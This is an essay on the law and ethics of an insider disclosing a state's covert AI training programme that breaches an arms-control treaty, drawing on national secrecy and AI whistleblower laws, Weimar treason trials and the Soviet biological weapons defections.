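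Russia's law comes closest to naming this act as treason. Article 275 of the Criminal Code covers a citizen who discloses a state secret to a foreign state, "an international or foreign organisation", or their representatives. Legislators added the reference to international organisations in 2012, so a Russian engineer could not rely on the American argument that a treaty body is not a foreign government. Telling inspectors about a training site is treason if the site was a state secret and the engineer learned of it through work.

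In April 2023, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia raised the maximum sentence for treason from 20 years to life. A July 2022 law had already made it treason to go over to the enemy's side in an armed conflict. That law also created a separate offence, Article 275.1, for citizens who cooperate confidentially with a foreign state or an international organisation to help it act against Russia's security. This offence carries up to eight years in prison and does not require anyone to hand over a secret. Private correspondence with a treaty body could qualify if a court accepted that the body's inspections threatened Russia's security. In theory, the criminal code lets the engineer avoid liability by confessing voluntarily and in time to prevent further harm.

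In Britain much depends on which of two statutes prosecutors choose. The Official Secrets Act 1989 covers leaks by officials and government contractors and has a maximum sentence of two years. Members of the intelligence services break it if they disclose anything about their work. For other officials and contractors, including an engineer at a defence site, prosecutors must show that the disclosure was damaging. In *R v Shayler* (2002), a case against a former MI5 officer who had gone to the press, the House of Lords held that the Act contains no public-interest defence. The judges thought insiders had adequate alternatives, because they could ask for permission to disclose and challenge a refusal in court. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises Parliament on reform, recommended a public-interest defence and an independent commissioner for complaints, but Parliament has enacted neither.

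The National Security Act 2023 is far harsher. Under section 1, a person who discloses protected information can go to prison for life. Prosecutors must prove that the person acted for a purpose they knew, or should have known, was prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. They must also prove a connection to a foreign power, and an intention to benefit one is enough. The definition of a foreign power covers governments, their agencies and governing parties, but not international organisations. A British engineer who wrote only to the treaty body would therefore have a better defence than a Russian one. That defence would be weaker if the engineer knew that the body shared its files with other governments.

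Arguing that keeping a treaty is in Britain's interests probably would not help the engineer. In *Chandler v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1964), anti-nuclear protesters who had planned to block a military airfield wanted to argue that disarmament was good for the country. The House of Lords held that defence policy was for the government to decide and that the jury could not consider the question. The case concerned an older secrets law, but judges would probably take a similar view of the new one.

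### Where the AI whistleblower laws stop

Legislators have begun to protect people who report dangers at AI companies. These laws address retaliation by employers and are designed for reports made to the government. They are of little use to an insider whose own government runs or protects the programme being reported.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the best-known example. It protects certain employees of frontier AI developers who report a catastrophic risk or a developer's violation of the act. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) summarises catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments narrowed the group who qualify, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final text covers employees whose job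 is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a network engineer would probably not qualify. Even a safety researcher is protected only when reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and officials running a secret project would no doubt insist that it was lawful.

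New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It adds no whistleblower protection, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general labour law. That law covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but only those made to a supervisor or an American public body.

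Federal law has no equivalent for AI workers yet. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It had not become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about it in August. They considered it the strongest proposal available because it would protect warnings about a substantial and specific danger even when nobody has broken a law. But it would protect only reports to employers, federal agencies and Congress. The Senate bill also lists as a reportable problem any security lapse that might let a foreign entity acquire advanced AI technology, so an engineer who sent training code to an international inspectorate could look more like someone to report than like a whistleblower.

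The logs of an unclassified site run by a private company may still be trade secrets. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that since 2016 federal law has granted immunity to people who disclose a trade secret to report a suspected violation of law. The disclosure must be confidential and made to a federal, state or local official or to a lawyer, so the immunity does not cover disclosure to a foreign inspector. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 also sets a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison for taking or passing on a trade secret knowing that this will benefit a foreign government.

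The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive is broader in most respects, and the EU's AI Act extends it to people who report violations of that act. But Article 3 of the directive leaves national security to the member states and does not affect their laws on classified information. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A French engineer could safely report that a commercial chatbot breaks EU rules, but neither law would protect them if they reported a secret military model.

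An AI researcher can take a serious risk by talking to outsiders even when no state secret is involved. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. OpenAI apologised for the terms and promised to leave them out of future contracts. But LawAI points out that AI companies can still use secrecy agreements to prevent most kinds of whistleblowing in most places, and that an agreement can deter an employee even if a court might not enforce it.

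All this happened in peacetime, and the employees wanted to warn their own public rather than foreign inspectors. SB 53 does not fully close the gap, because it does not protect disclosures to the press or to private organisations that evaluate AI models. A treaty that named its inspectors as permitted contacts could still leave room for argument about what an employee told them and how.

### Principles and judgments on the whistleblower's side

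Some lawyers and judges, however, have pushed for more protection for people who make such reports. The most ambitious attempt is the Tshwane Principles, which 22 organisations and academic centres completed in South Africa in 2013 after consulting more than 500 experts. The principles would allow officials to go public with evidence of serious wrongdoing if internal complaints had failed or would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Officials could reveal no more than was reasonably necessary to expose the wrongdoing. The principles also say that someone who does not meet these conditions should still be able to argue in court that the public interest in disclosure outweighed the interest in secrecy.

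One passage in the principles treats a state's possession or acquisition of nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction as a matter of overriding public interest. The state should not keep this secret, although it may protect the details of how the weapons work. An insider could try to extend this to a dangerous AI model, arguing that the public should know about the training run even if the code and the trained model stay secret. The visit scheme that Baker and colleagues propose limits disclosure in a similar way.

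The comparison is limited, because a large AI model is not a weapon of mass destruction merely because a treaty limits it. The principles also list the wrongdoing that officials may expose, and breaking an international agreement is not on the list. An insider would have to show that the violation falls under another category, such as a danger to public safety. More importantly, no state has to follow the principles. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe endorsed them in October 2013, but it cannot make law for the council's members.

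The European Court of Human Rights can issue binding judgments, and it has protected some people who disclosed official information. Iacob Guja, who ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office, was dismissed after passing letters to a newspaper that suggested politicians were interfering in criminal cases. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the court found that the dismissal violated freedom of expression. It considered whether Guja had another effective way to report, whether the information was authentic and of public interest, the damage the disclosure did, Guja's motive and the severity of the punishment. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the court confirmed that protection can extend to information about lawful conduct if it adds to an important public debate. This could help an insider who cannot tell whether a project breaks the treaty.

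*Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013) is closer to the engineer's situation. Constantin Bucur monitored telephone lines for the Romanian intelligence service and noticed signs that it was illegally tapping journalists and politicians. He complained to his superiors, who were hostile. He then went to a member of the parliamentary committee that supervised the service, and the member suggested going public. After Bucur played recordings at a press conference in 1996, a military court gave him a suspended two-year sentence. The European judges found a violation, partly because the Romanian courts had refused to consider whether the material should have been classified top secret.

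Bucur waited more than 16 years after the press conference for that judgment. His disclosure also went to the Romanian public and concerned illegal surveillance of Romanians, which makes it easier to defend than a letter that a foreign government will read. In *Pasko v. Russia* (2009), by contrast, the court found no violation. Russian courts had sentenced Grigory Pasko, a naval officer and journalist who had written about the navy's nuclear waste, to four years for treason. They found that he had kept notes of a secret naval meeting and intended to pass them to a Japanese journalist. The European court accepted that the state could punish a serving officer for this.

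War weakens the court's protection further. A government may suspend some Convention rights, including freedom of expression, as far as a war strictly requires, and Ukraine notified the Council of Europe of such a measure after the 2022 invasion. Russia left the Convention system in September 2022, and the United States and China were never in it, so the court has no authority over the three states whose covert AI programmes other governments would probably fear most.

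### Making a treaty's promise count in court

Article X of the draft agreement would forbid governments to prosecute a protected whistleblower, but in many countries, signing and ratifying such a clause would not by itself give the engineer a defence. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows why in the United States. The International Court of Justice had ruled that American courts must review the convictions of a group of Mexican prisoners, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Supreme Court agreed that the United States had an international obligation but held that it did not bind Texas courts, because the treaties did not take direct effect and Congress had passed no law to carry them out. It also held that the president could not make the obligation binding on his own. American judges could easily read Article X, which would require governments to prevent retaliation,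 as another promise that Congress still has to put into law.

Congress would need to state that a qualifying report to the treaty body is not an offence under sections 793, 794 and 798, the statute on government employees, or the trade-secret laws. It would also need to add the treaty body to the list of recipients in the intelligence whistleblower law. A president could make some of these changes faster. For example, section 798 applies to disclosures to an "unauthorized person", and the president may decide who is authorised. But the president could withdraw that authorisation on the first day of a war. An act of Congress would last longer, although a later Congress could repeal it. American courts also follow a newer statute when it clearly conflicts with an older treaty.

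Britain would also need an act of Parliament, because treaties do not change British law on their own. Article 111 of China's Criminal Law punishes people who supply secrets "unlawfully", so the National People's Congress could leave that law unchanged and pass a separate one that makes reports to the treaty body lawful. However, China's Foreign Relations Law of 2023 requires that the application of treaties not harm sovereignty, national security or the public interest, so the new law would have to override that condition explicitly. Russia's Constitution already gives ratified treaties priority over ordinary statutes. In theory, a Russian engineer could rely on Article X without any change to Article 275, but few defence lawyers would advise doing so.

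States have made a broad promise like this before. The Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture, adopted in 2002, forbids member states to punish anyone for giving information, "whether true or false", to its international inspectors. Britain has joined it, but the United States, China and Russia have not. Germany's criminal code makes a partial exception for secrets about arms-control violations hidden from the country's treaty partners.

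The protocol's wording also avoids a weakness in Article X, which protects only honest and credible reports without saying who decides which reports qualify. An engineer who has to prove honesty at trial may spend months in custody first, and the government may refuse to declassify the evidence that would show the report was true. A law that fulfilled Article X's promise would let a judge decide before trial whether a report is protected, make the prosecutor prove bad faith, and require the court to dismiss the case if the government withheld the relevant records. It would also have to state that the protection continues in wartime, since judges might otherwise put emergency secrecy laws first.

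## Does a citizen owe silence about the state's own treaty breach?

Secrecy laws usually leave open whether a state's breach of its own treaty can be a legitimate secret. German judges faced this question repeatedly in the 1920s and ruled that it could. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army, the Reichswehr, to 100,000 men and banned a German air force. The Reichswehr soon began evading these limits, sometimes with the cabinet's knowledge and sometimes without it. When pacifist journalists wrote about the violations, prosecutors charged some of them with treason.

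The defendants were journalists rather than insiders who had promised to keep secrets, so their cases were in one respect easier than the engineer's. Their cases also involved the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors had imposed on Germany, whereas states would presumably choose to join an AI agreement. Tscheu (2026) explains in *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism* that the other European states had not disarmed as the treaty envisaged, which helped create support for secret rearmament across the German parties.

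### Loyalty before the treaty

Prosecutors relied on two prewar laws. Section 92 of the Criminal Code punished publishing news that the government needed to keep from other governments for the "good of the Reich". The Espionage Act of 1914 covered military secrets more broadly. Penalties ranged from six months in a fortress to 15 years in a harsh prison. Fortress detention was mild, and political offenders often considered it honourable.

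At first the chief prosecutor, Ludwig Ebermayer, read Section 92 narrowly. In a 1922 opinion he wrote that revealing a forbidden arms depot was not treason in itself, because the government could show the Allies that it was trying to comply. The disclosure became criminal only if it implied that the authorities favoured or tolerated the violation. Ebermayer also warned that a prosecution could do more harm than the disclosure, since it would suggest the government had something to hide. This reading protected a journalist who exposed a few disobedient officers, but not one who exposed a violation by the government itself, which is what a covert AI programme would be.

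The supreme court, the Reichsgericht, went further in 1923, in the case closest to wartime. French and Belgian troops had occupied the Ruhr that January because Germany was behind on its reparations. Walter Oehme reported in a newsletter with some foreign subscribers that nationalist groups were recruiting and expected war. He also told a London-based news agency about a secret meeting where ministers and generals had discussed a self-defence force for the eastern border. The court sentenced him to a year in prison after a closed hearing.

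The judges declared Oehme's reports untrue, but Tscheu notes that whether they were true affected only the sentence. The judges reasoned that the treaty bound states and gave individual citizens no right to expose violations. In their view, a citizen had to be loyal to Germany, and "the interests of a foreign country are of no concern to him". Even the republican and social democratic newspapers did not contest the judgment. With foreign troops in the Ruhr, journalists who might have defended Oehme in calmer times accepted that security came first.

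Relations with France had improved by the next important trial. In March 1925, 80 soldiers drowned in a ferry accident on the river Weser during an army exercise. Berthold Jacob wrote in the newspaper *Das Andere Deutschland* that many of the dead were temporary volunteers, whom the army was using to get around the limit of 100,000 men. Ebermayer and the Foreign Office delayed the case against Jacob and the paper's editor, Fritz Küster, because a public trial might have disrupted talks with the former Allies. A new chief prosecutor revived it at the end of 1926.

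In March 1928 the Reichsgericht convicted both men of treason and sentenced them to nine months in a fortress. It found Jacob's claims false but held that even a false report could help the former enemies accuse Germany of violating the treaty. Neither man served the sentence, because parliament passed an amnesty for political offences that year.

The court also faulted the two journalists for publishing before complaining to the authorities. Their lawyers answered that the defence ministry never responded to such complaints. According to the ministry's internal minutes, Defence Minister Wilhelm Groener confirmed that in the mid-1920s the ministry and the troops had worked against each other and nobody could tell which of them should receive a complaint. The judges considered this irrelevant because Jacob and Küster had not tried to complain. A court that reasons this way can demand an internal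 complaint from every whistleblower, however hopeless.

### The *Weltbühne* case

Walter Kreiser, an aviation expert, had better information than Jacob. In March 1929 he published a pseudonymous article in the weekly *Die Weltbühne* about two disguised military flying units. One belonged to the navy and passed as a coastal department of the airline Lufthansa. The other, known as Department M, was at an airfield in Berlin. Kreiser wrote that the army had moved it to the other side of the airfield and renamed it so that officials would not have to explain the "M" if a member of parliament asked about it again. Each unit had 30 to 40 aircraft, and Kreiser hinted that some were abroad.

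Prosecutors charged Kreiser and the magazine's editor, Carl von Ossietzky. On November 23, 1931, the Reichsgericht sentenced each of them to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets under the Espionage Act. The BGH (1992), Germany's Federal Court of Justice, later summarised the reasoning. A military expert had confirmed under oath that both units were disguised military establishments, so the judges accepted that the central claims were true. They held that foreign armies could use the details to send agents or adjust their own plans, and that accusing Germany of breaking the treaty could have unwelcome consequences abroad. They also held that citizens had no right to denounce violations of international law in public and could seek enforcement only through the competent bodies at home.

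Those bodies included the ministry responsible for the secret units. According to Kreiser, a question in parliament had only led to the units being better disguised. What he described was already illegal under two German decrees of 1926, which made it a crime to build military aircraft or give military flying lessons that the treaty forbade. The maximum penalty was three months in prison, while Kreiser and Ossietzky were sentenced to eighteen months for disclosing the violation.

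Kreiser fled to France before serving his sentence and, while there, published accounts of the secret trial. Ossietzky went to prison in May 1932 and came out in December under another amnesty. The Nazis arrested him again in 1933. He received the Nobel Peace Prize while in their custody and died in 1938 from the effects of his imprisonment. The verdict also failed to keep the secret because, as the *New York Evening Post* observed, the court had effectively confirmed the accusation, shortly before a disarmament conference at which Germany wanted to appear compliant.

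Many historians have attributed these judgments to the judges' hostility towards the republic, but Tscheu disputes this as a general explanation. The Reichsgericht convicted journalists of this offence in only 11 cases during the Weimar years, most of which involved journalists with communist connections, and the Foreign Office had many investigations of pacifists dropped. For most of the period the court followed the Foreign Office's view of what was good for Germany, although in 1931 it preferred the army's. Even if Tscheu is right, a whistleblower has little reason to feel reassured, because the court still let the government that had broken the treaty advise it on how much harm the disclosure had done.

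### The refusal to reopen the case

Ossietzky's daughter, Rosalinde Ossietzky-Palm, applied to have the conviction reopened. A Berlin court rejected the application in 1991, and the BGH dismissed an appeal on December 3, 1992. Without endorsing the 1931 judgment, the BGH ruled that a mistake of law, however serious, was not enough to reopen a final verdict unless the facts behind the verdict were also wrong or a judge had acted dishonestly.

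Ossietzky-Palm submitted opinions from two historians that the French army already knew about Germany's secret air force. The BGH wanted evidence that foreign governments had known the particular facts for which Ossietzky was convicted. The historians cited a French intelligence report, but it was dated March 18, 1929, six days after the article appeared.

Another argument was that the judges had deliberately misapplied the law by treating an unconstitutional violation of the treaty as a secret. The BGH said this argument came too late and would have failed anyway, because the judges' view had not been completely untenable by the legal standards of 1931. Tscheu (2024), in *Publizistischer Landesverrat in der Weimarer Republik*, describes the angry response. The lawyer Ingo Müller asked whether the BGH meant the legal standards of democrats or those of Nazi sympathisers. In November 1993 Meyer,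 de With and colleagues (1993), in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Wiederaufnahmerechts*, proposed on behalf of the Social Democrats that errors in applying the law should become a ground for reopening a case, but parliament did not adopt this. A whistleblower who hopes a later government will clear their name should probably not rely on the ordinary courts to do it.

### What West Germany changed

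By then West Germany had rejected the Weimar rule for future cases. Under section 93(2) of the Criminal Code, which dates from a 1968 reform, a fact is not a state secret if it violates arms limits agreed with other states and Germany has hidden it from its treaty partners. The same applies to facts that violate the free democratic order. Tscheu concludes that the articles of the 1920s would no longer be punishable.

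Section 97a removes part of this protection. Under the text in Universität Marburg's *Auszug aus dem Strafgesetzbuch*, anyone who passes such an illegal secret to a foreign power or its intermediary, and thereby creates a danger of serious harm to Germany's external security, faces the same punishment as a traitor. That punishment is at least a year in prison and can be life in especially serious cases. The law therefore treats the same job logs differently depending on where the engineer sends them.

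A journalist who publishes the logs is the best protected, because the logs contain no state secret and section 97a applies to passing information to a foreign power, not to publishing it. A foreign power can read the published logs too, but lawmakers could defend the distinction by arguing that publication, unlike a private message, also informs German voters, who can then hold the government to account.

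An engineer who sends the logs to an enemy government commits treason if the disclosure creates the required danger, which prosecutors could probably prove easily during a war. Sending them to a friendly treaty partner would fall under the same section, but the danger would be harder to prove.

It is unclear whether Section 97a covers a report to a treaty body. The section does not mention international organisations, so the engineer could argue that an independent inspectorate is neither a foreign power nor an intermediary. That argument would be weak under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, because the treaty body would have to share the report with the United States and China. Under German law, the engineer is safest leaking to the press, but Article X of the draft does not expressly protect such leaks.

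Even then, the engineer may have less legal protection than the journalist. Section 353b, available in English on the website Lewik, separately punishes officials and others under a formal duty of secrecy who unlawfully disclose confidential information and endanger important public interests. Journalists who only receive, evaluate or publish the material are exempt from liability for assisting the disclosure. An engineer with a government security clearance could therefore avoid a treason conviction and still go to prison, although the engineer could argue from the word "unlawfully" that nobody has to keep an illegal secret.

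Section 97b covers insiders who wrongly believe they are exposing a violation. Suppose the engineer reveals a secret military training run, believing it violates the treaty, but the treaty allows it. The engineer is liable if the mistake was their own fault, if they were not trying to stop the supposed violation, or if disclosure was not an appropriate way to stop it. Disclosure is normally not appropriate unless the person has first asked a member of the federal parliament, the Bundestag, for help. Officials and soldiers must also have approached a superior. An insider who is certain of a violation could skip these steps, but few can be that certain, so a careful one would follow them anyway.

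The law's wording would also cause difficulty in an AI case, because Section 93(2) concerns arms limitations. A cap on training compute would apply to commercial chatbots as well as military systems, so a court could decide that it is not an arms limitation. Negotiators could avoid this problem by asking each state to exclude breaches of the AI agreement from its definition of a state secret.

### The moral case for disclosure

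These laws decide when the state may punish an insider. Whether the insider does wrong by speaking is a separate question. The argument for disclosure can be set out in four steps:

1. The treaty binds the state, so the state had no right to start the programme.
2. The breach endangers everyone, including the state's own citizens.
3. Nobody inside the state will stop it.
4. An insider may therefore disclose it.

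The Reichsgericht answered the first step of the argument by saying that the treaty did not bind citizens. Even if that is true, the argument can succeed by showing that the government has a weaker claim on the engineer's silence when it uses that silence to hide its own violation.

The engineer has also promised to keep secrets. In *The Ethics of Whistleblowing* (2019), the philosopher Eric Boot argues that disclosing classified information is wrong in itself because officials have accepted a duty of secrecy. He thinks the need to expose grave wrongdoing can outweigh that duty. On this view, the engineer's promise still counts after a treaty violation, and a minor violation would not justify breaking it. If a training run exceeds the cap by two per cent because somebody miscounted the chips, the engineer should probably tell a manager.

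An unfair treaty would also weaken the first step. Many Germans thought they had no duty to obey Versailles. But the political philosopher Candice Delmas offers a reason for disclosure that does not depend on the treaty being fair. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), she describes such disclosures as a form of political vigilantism, because one person overrides the limits the state has set around its secrets. She thinks they can still be justified if the whistleblower shows restraint and reveals something the public ought to know and debate. Germans who hated Versailles still had an interest in knowing that their government was risking foreign retaliation. Her argument supports Kreiser's article, which informed the public, better than it would support a private letter to the French general staff.

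The second step could be stronger for AI than it was in Weimar. A secret German air force mainly threatened other countries. A forbidden training run that might produce a system nobody can control also threatens people living next to the data centre. But the engineer may know only that the run is too large. The political theorist Rahul Sagar argues in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that a whistleblower needs clear and convincing evidence of an abuse of authority and must not cause disproportionate harm to public safety. He worries that officials who see only part of a secret programme will misjudge it.

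The engineer can reply that the government acknowledged the danger when it signed a treaty with that cap. This reply has some force, but negotiators may have set the cap well below the level at which they expected danger, to leave a margin for cheating. A breach of the cap therefore does not prove that anyone is at risk.

On the third step, Boot would generally require an insider to try less drastic routes first. Sagar doubts that those routes work, because courts and legislatures depend on the executive for most of what they know about its secrets, and therefore accepts unauthorised disclosure as a check on government, despite its dangers. The Weimar cases support this doubt, but they also show why critics want internal complaints. Jacob relied heavily on hearsay, and an official with access to the records could have corrected him. An internal complaint achieves little if the people who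 would hear it approved the AI programme, and it may prevent the engineer from reporting at all. An engineer who does not know who approved the programme has a stronger duty to ask.

Even if all three premises are true, they do not show who should receive the information. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Leaks* (2018), accepts that some government secrets are justified and describes whistleblowers as taking a moral risk that their fellow citizens can judge only afterwards. Citizens cannot judge it if the report goes only to a foreign intelligence service. They may not be able to judge it if the report goes to a treaty body that keeps its files closed, although such a body can at least send inspectors.

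Sagar and Delmas disagree about whether whistleblowers should identify themselves. Sagar wants them to, so that the public can look for partisan or selfish motives. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), Delmas argues that justified disobedience can be covert and that people who engage in it need not accept punishment. Where the penalty may be death, most people could not meet Sagar's condition. A treaty body could partly satisfy it by learning the engineer's identity and questioning them without publishing their name.

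### When the enemy is cheating too

The most serious objection arises in war. Suppose the enemy started the war, is running a forbidden programme of its own, and has no insiders who dare to report it. The engineer's letter then stops only one of the two violations, and the aggressor may finish first. Even if all three premises are true, the disclosure can leave everyone worse off. Citizens of the attacked state could reasonably feel that the engineer had disarmed them.

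Walzer's earlier book *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) gives the objection a theoretical basis. It argues that in a "supreme emergency", when a community faces an imminent threat as terrible as a Nazi victory, its leaders may break even basic rules of war if nothing else can save it. The example is Britain's bombing of German cities in 1940, when it seemed to have no other way to fight back. If such an emergency can excuse bombing civilians, it can presumably excuse exceeding a limit on computing power. An insider who exposes the breach might then help bring about the catastrophe that the breach was meant to prevent.

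Governments can stretch this reasoning a long way. According to notes by Ossietzky's lawyer, which the BGH cites, the Reichsgericht accepted in 1931 that the army could feel obliged to build an air force by a necessity above the written law, even though nobody was invading Germany. A state that wants to hide an AI programme can always claim that its enemy has one, and the engineer usually cannot check.

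A government with evidence of enemy cheating can act openly. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a party, under certain conditions, to suspend a treaty in response to another party's serious breach. Leaders may have real military reasons to prefer secrecy, because an announcement would reveal their sources or make the enemy hurry. But those reasons do not explain why the government should keep assuring neutral parties that it is complying.

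The strength of the objection depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent. If the danger is that one country will gain a decisive military advantage, a second programme may deter the first, and the engineer has a strong reason to stay silent while the aggressor's programme continues. If the danger is that developers will lose control of the system, a second programme adds another chance of disaster and protects nobody. Experts disagree about which danger is greater, and the engineer may not know.

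The engineer can also limit what the report contains. The treaty body needs the site's location and the size of the run, but not the training code, the model or the military plans for using it. Even the location could help an enemy that wants to attack the site, so the recipient matters as much as the content. An insider who believes the run could escape its developers' control, has good evidence and has no one at home to turn to does not owe the state silence about its existence. But the insider owes it to fellow citizens to take considerable care to keep the report from the army attacking them, and may have to stay silent if no available channel can do that.

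## What did the Soviet biological weapons defectors reveal, and what followed?

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a laboratory in Leningrad, told British intelligence that the Soviet Union was secretly developing biological weapons. A treaty had banned this since 1975, but it had not set up a body to which Pasechnik could have reported the violation. The Soviet case is probably the closest precedent for a covert AI programme, because the state hid a large scientific effort behind real civilian work until insiders exposed it to a rival power.

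The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of biological weapons. Britain's draft had also banned research and provided for inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The book, by Milton Leitenberg and the arms-control scholar Raymond Zilinskas, is the fullest history of the programme and draws on interviews with former Soviet weapons scientists.

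The United States had renounced its biological weapons in November 1969 and soon destroyed its stocks. Soviet leaders instead approved a huge expansion of their programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the convention. The whole programme became illegal when the convention took effect in 1975.

Biologists had helped bring about the expansion. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov won money for genetics, where Soviet science had fallen far behind, by promising new weapons. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Many of the people who could have reported the programme therefore owed their laboratories to it. Pasechnik later told Urban, in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (1993), that colleagues saw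 no reason to give up well-paid work.

### How Biopreparat hid its purpose

In 1974 the Soviet government founded Biopreparat, an agency that was supposed to develop civilian biotechnology. It employed some 30,000 to 40,000 people. The whole biological weapons programme, which also included parts of the defence, agriculture and health ministries, involved about 65,000, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

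The cover story was hard to disprove because part of it was true. Biopreparat made vaccines and antibiotics, and some of its facilities did nothing illegal. Several factories would switch to making weapons only if a major war approached, so until then their workers mostly saw ordinary production.

Biopreparat also divided the secret work between distant sites. Pasechnik's institute was in the middle of Leningrad, so it tested its methods on the weakened strains used in vaccines. Obolensk, near Moscow, produced the bacteria that cause plague and anthrax, while Koltsovo in Siberia worked on lethal viruses. Scientists tested the resulting agents on tethered animals on an island in the Aral Sea. A technician in Leningrad could spend years measuring how a harmless microbe survived in a spray without seeing the dangerous one.

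Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the highest decisions, such as the orders to plan how the army would use the weapons. Zilinskas found that they picked up some of this anyway, from military scientists who talked during joint work or while relaxing. Such information was hearsay. Pasechnik, for example, never read the memorandum in which Ovchinnikov had reportedly proposed the programme, and knew of its contents only from friends.

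Pasechnik, who had run a weapons institute for about a decade, also said he did not know the work broke a treaty until after he defected. Christopher Davis, a British intelligence officer who debriefed him and later visited Soviet laboratories, thought some staff there had probably never heard of the convention. Such staff could report weapons work that troubled them, but could not have known it violated a treaty. The visit scheme that Baker and colleagues propose for AI would have helped, because employees would read what their government had declared. A scientist trying to make plague resistant to antibiotics would have recognised that a declaration of purely peaceful research was false.

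The KGB, the Soviet security service, gave the staff a reason to stay loyal. Former scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they had to attend briefings where officers claimed the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found this a crude appeal to patriotism, but they had no way to check the claim, which was false. An insider who kept silent because they believed the United States was cheating too would have been misled.

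Leitenberg recounts that the FBI and the US Army encouraged the same belief until 1971 by using a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American programme had survived the 1969 decision. He concludes from interviews with Soviet officials that the deception did not affect their decision to violate the convention.

### Warnings that settled nothing

Western governments had human sources on the Soviet programme long before Pasechnik. During the Second World War, German intelligence questioned Soviet prisoners who had worked in military laboratories, and two German officers passed the results to the Americans in 1945. Zilinskas judges that much of this information was useful, though some was wrong. But it described the programme of the 1930s and 1940s, which no treaty had yet forbidden.

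The best-known warning came in 1979, when a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores and people downwind fell ill and died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected a leak, but even proving it would not have shown how large the programme was or what else it was developing.

Many officials were not looking for such a programme. Davis (1999) recalls in *Nuclear blindness* that Western governments had closed intelligence desks and cut budgets after the convention, and that a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous" in 1979. By the mid-1980s analysts were more worried, and the Defense Intelligence Agency set out the American case in a public booklet, *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*. Davis told Frontline (*Dr. Christopher Davis*) that British analysts were by then firmly convinced, but that academic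 critics doubted them and politicians wanted to be very sure before accusing Moscow. He said the analysts had the bones of the programme but lacked detail about the weapons.

Friendly contact between scientists did not supply that detail. *Meeting of Working Groups of the US National Academy of Sciences* records that American and Soviet scientists met in Moscow on October 6, 1989, to discuss the control of biological weapons. The meeting took place a few weeks before Pasechnik defected, and its host was the Shemyakin Institute, which Ovchinnikov had once directed. The institute's later director has said that it was one of the main institutes carrying out the secret decrees on what Russians now call "biosecurity".

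### Pasechnik's defection

Pasechnik was 38 when a general offered him an institute of his own, an unusual honour. Nobody told him directly what it was for, but he worked it out from top-secret documents he received as director. The institute began serious work in 1980. From 1983 to 1985 it studied tularaemia, an illness people can catch from rabbits, and in 1984 Biopreparat ordered intensive work on plague to start in 1985.

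He told Urban that he defected because the work disgusted him and he wanted to help stop it. He had begun planning in 1988, but the authorities had never let him travel abroad. In 1989 they rewarded his good service with a business trip to France to complete a purchase of laboratory equipment. He went to the British embassy in Paris instead. (Urban's article places the defection in Britain, but other accounts agree on Paris.) British intelligence confirmed his identity within hours and flew him to England.

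Davis and other specialists then questioned him for months. Pasechnik told them the programme was far larger and more advanced than they had thought, and that part of it was strategic, meaning the weapons could decide the outcome of a whole war. The agents included plague and smallpox, which spread from person to person. He also described efforts to engineer a strain of plague that Western antibiotics could not treat, but said his colleagues had not succeeded by the time he left.

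Pasechnik's rank made his account credible, because he could name sites, explain what each one did and recount what Biopreparat's governing council had discussed. David Kelly argues in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that only Pasechnik's defection provided intelligence credible enough to get the attention of British and American leaders. Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the later site visits, found that they confirmed Pasechnik's account of the places the teams saw.

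Even so, Pasechnik's report came more than 14 years after the convention took effect. It was still useful because the laboratories, staff and microbes were all still there. An AI insider who waited that long would be describing a model that the state had finished, used and perhaps replaced many times. Once Pasechnik had decided to act, his delay was mostly a wait for a passport, which the authorities gave him when East–West relations were improving. A state at war would probably have kept him at home.

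### Private pressure and official denials

Britain shared Pasechnik's report with the United States early on, but neither government published it. President George H. W. Bush did not raise the matter when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta that December. Both governments had other business with Gorbachev, above all the future of Germany, and they did not want to weaken him. Davis said the policy, which came from the very top, was to settle the problem quietly. The British press did not name Pasechnik until January 1993.

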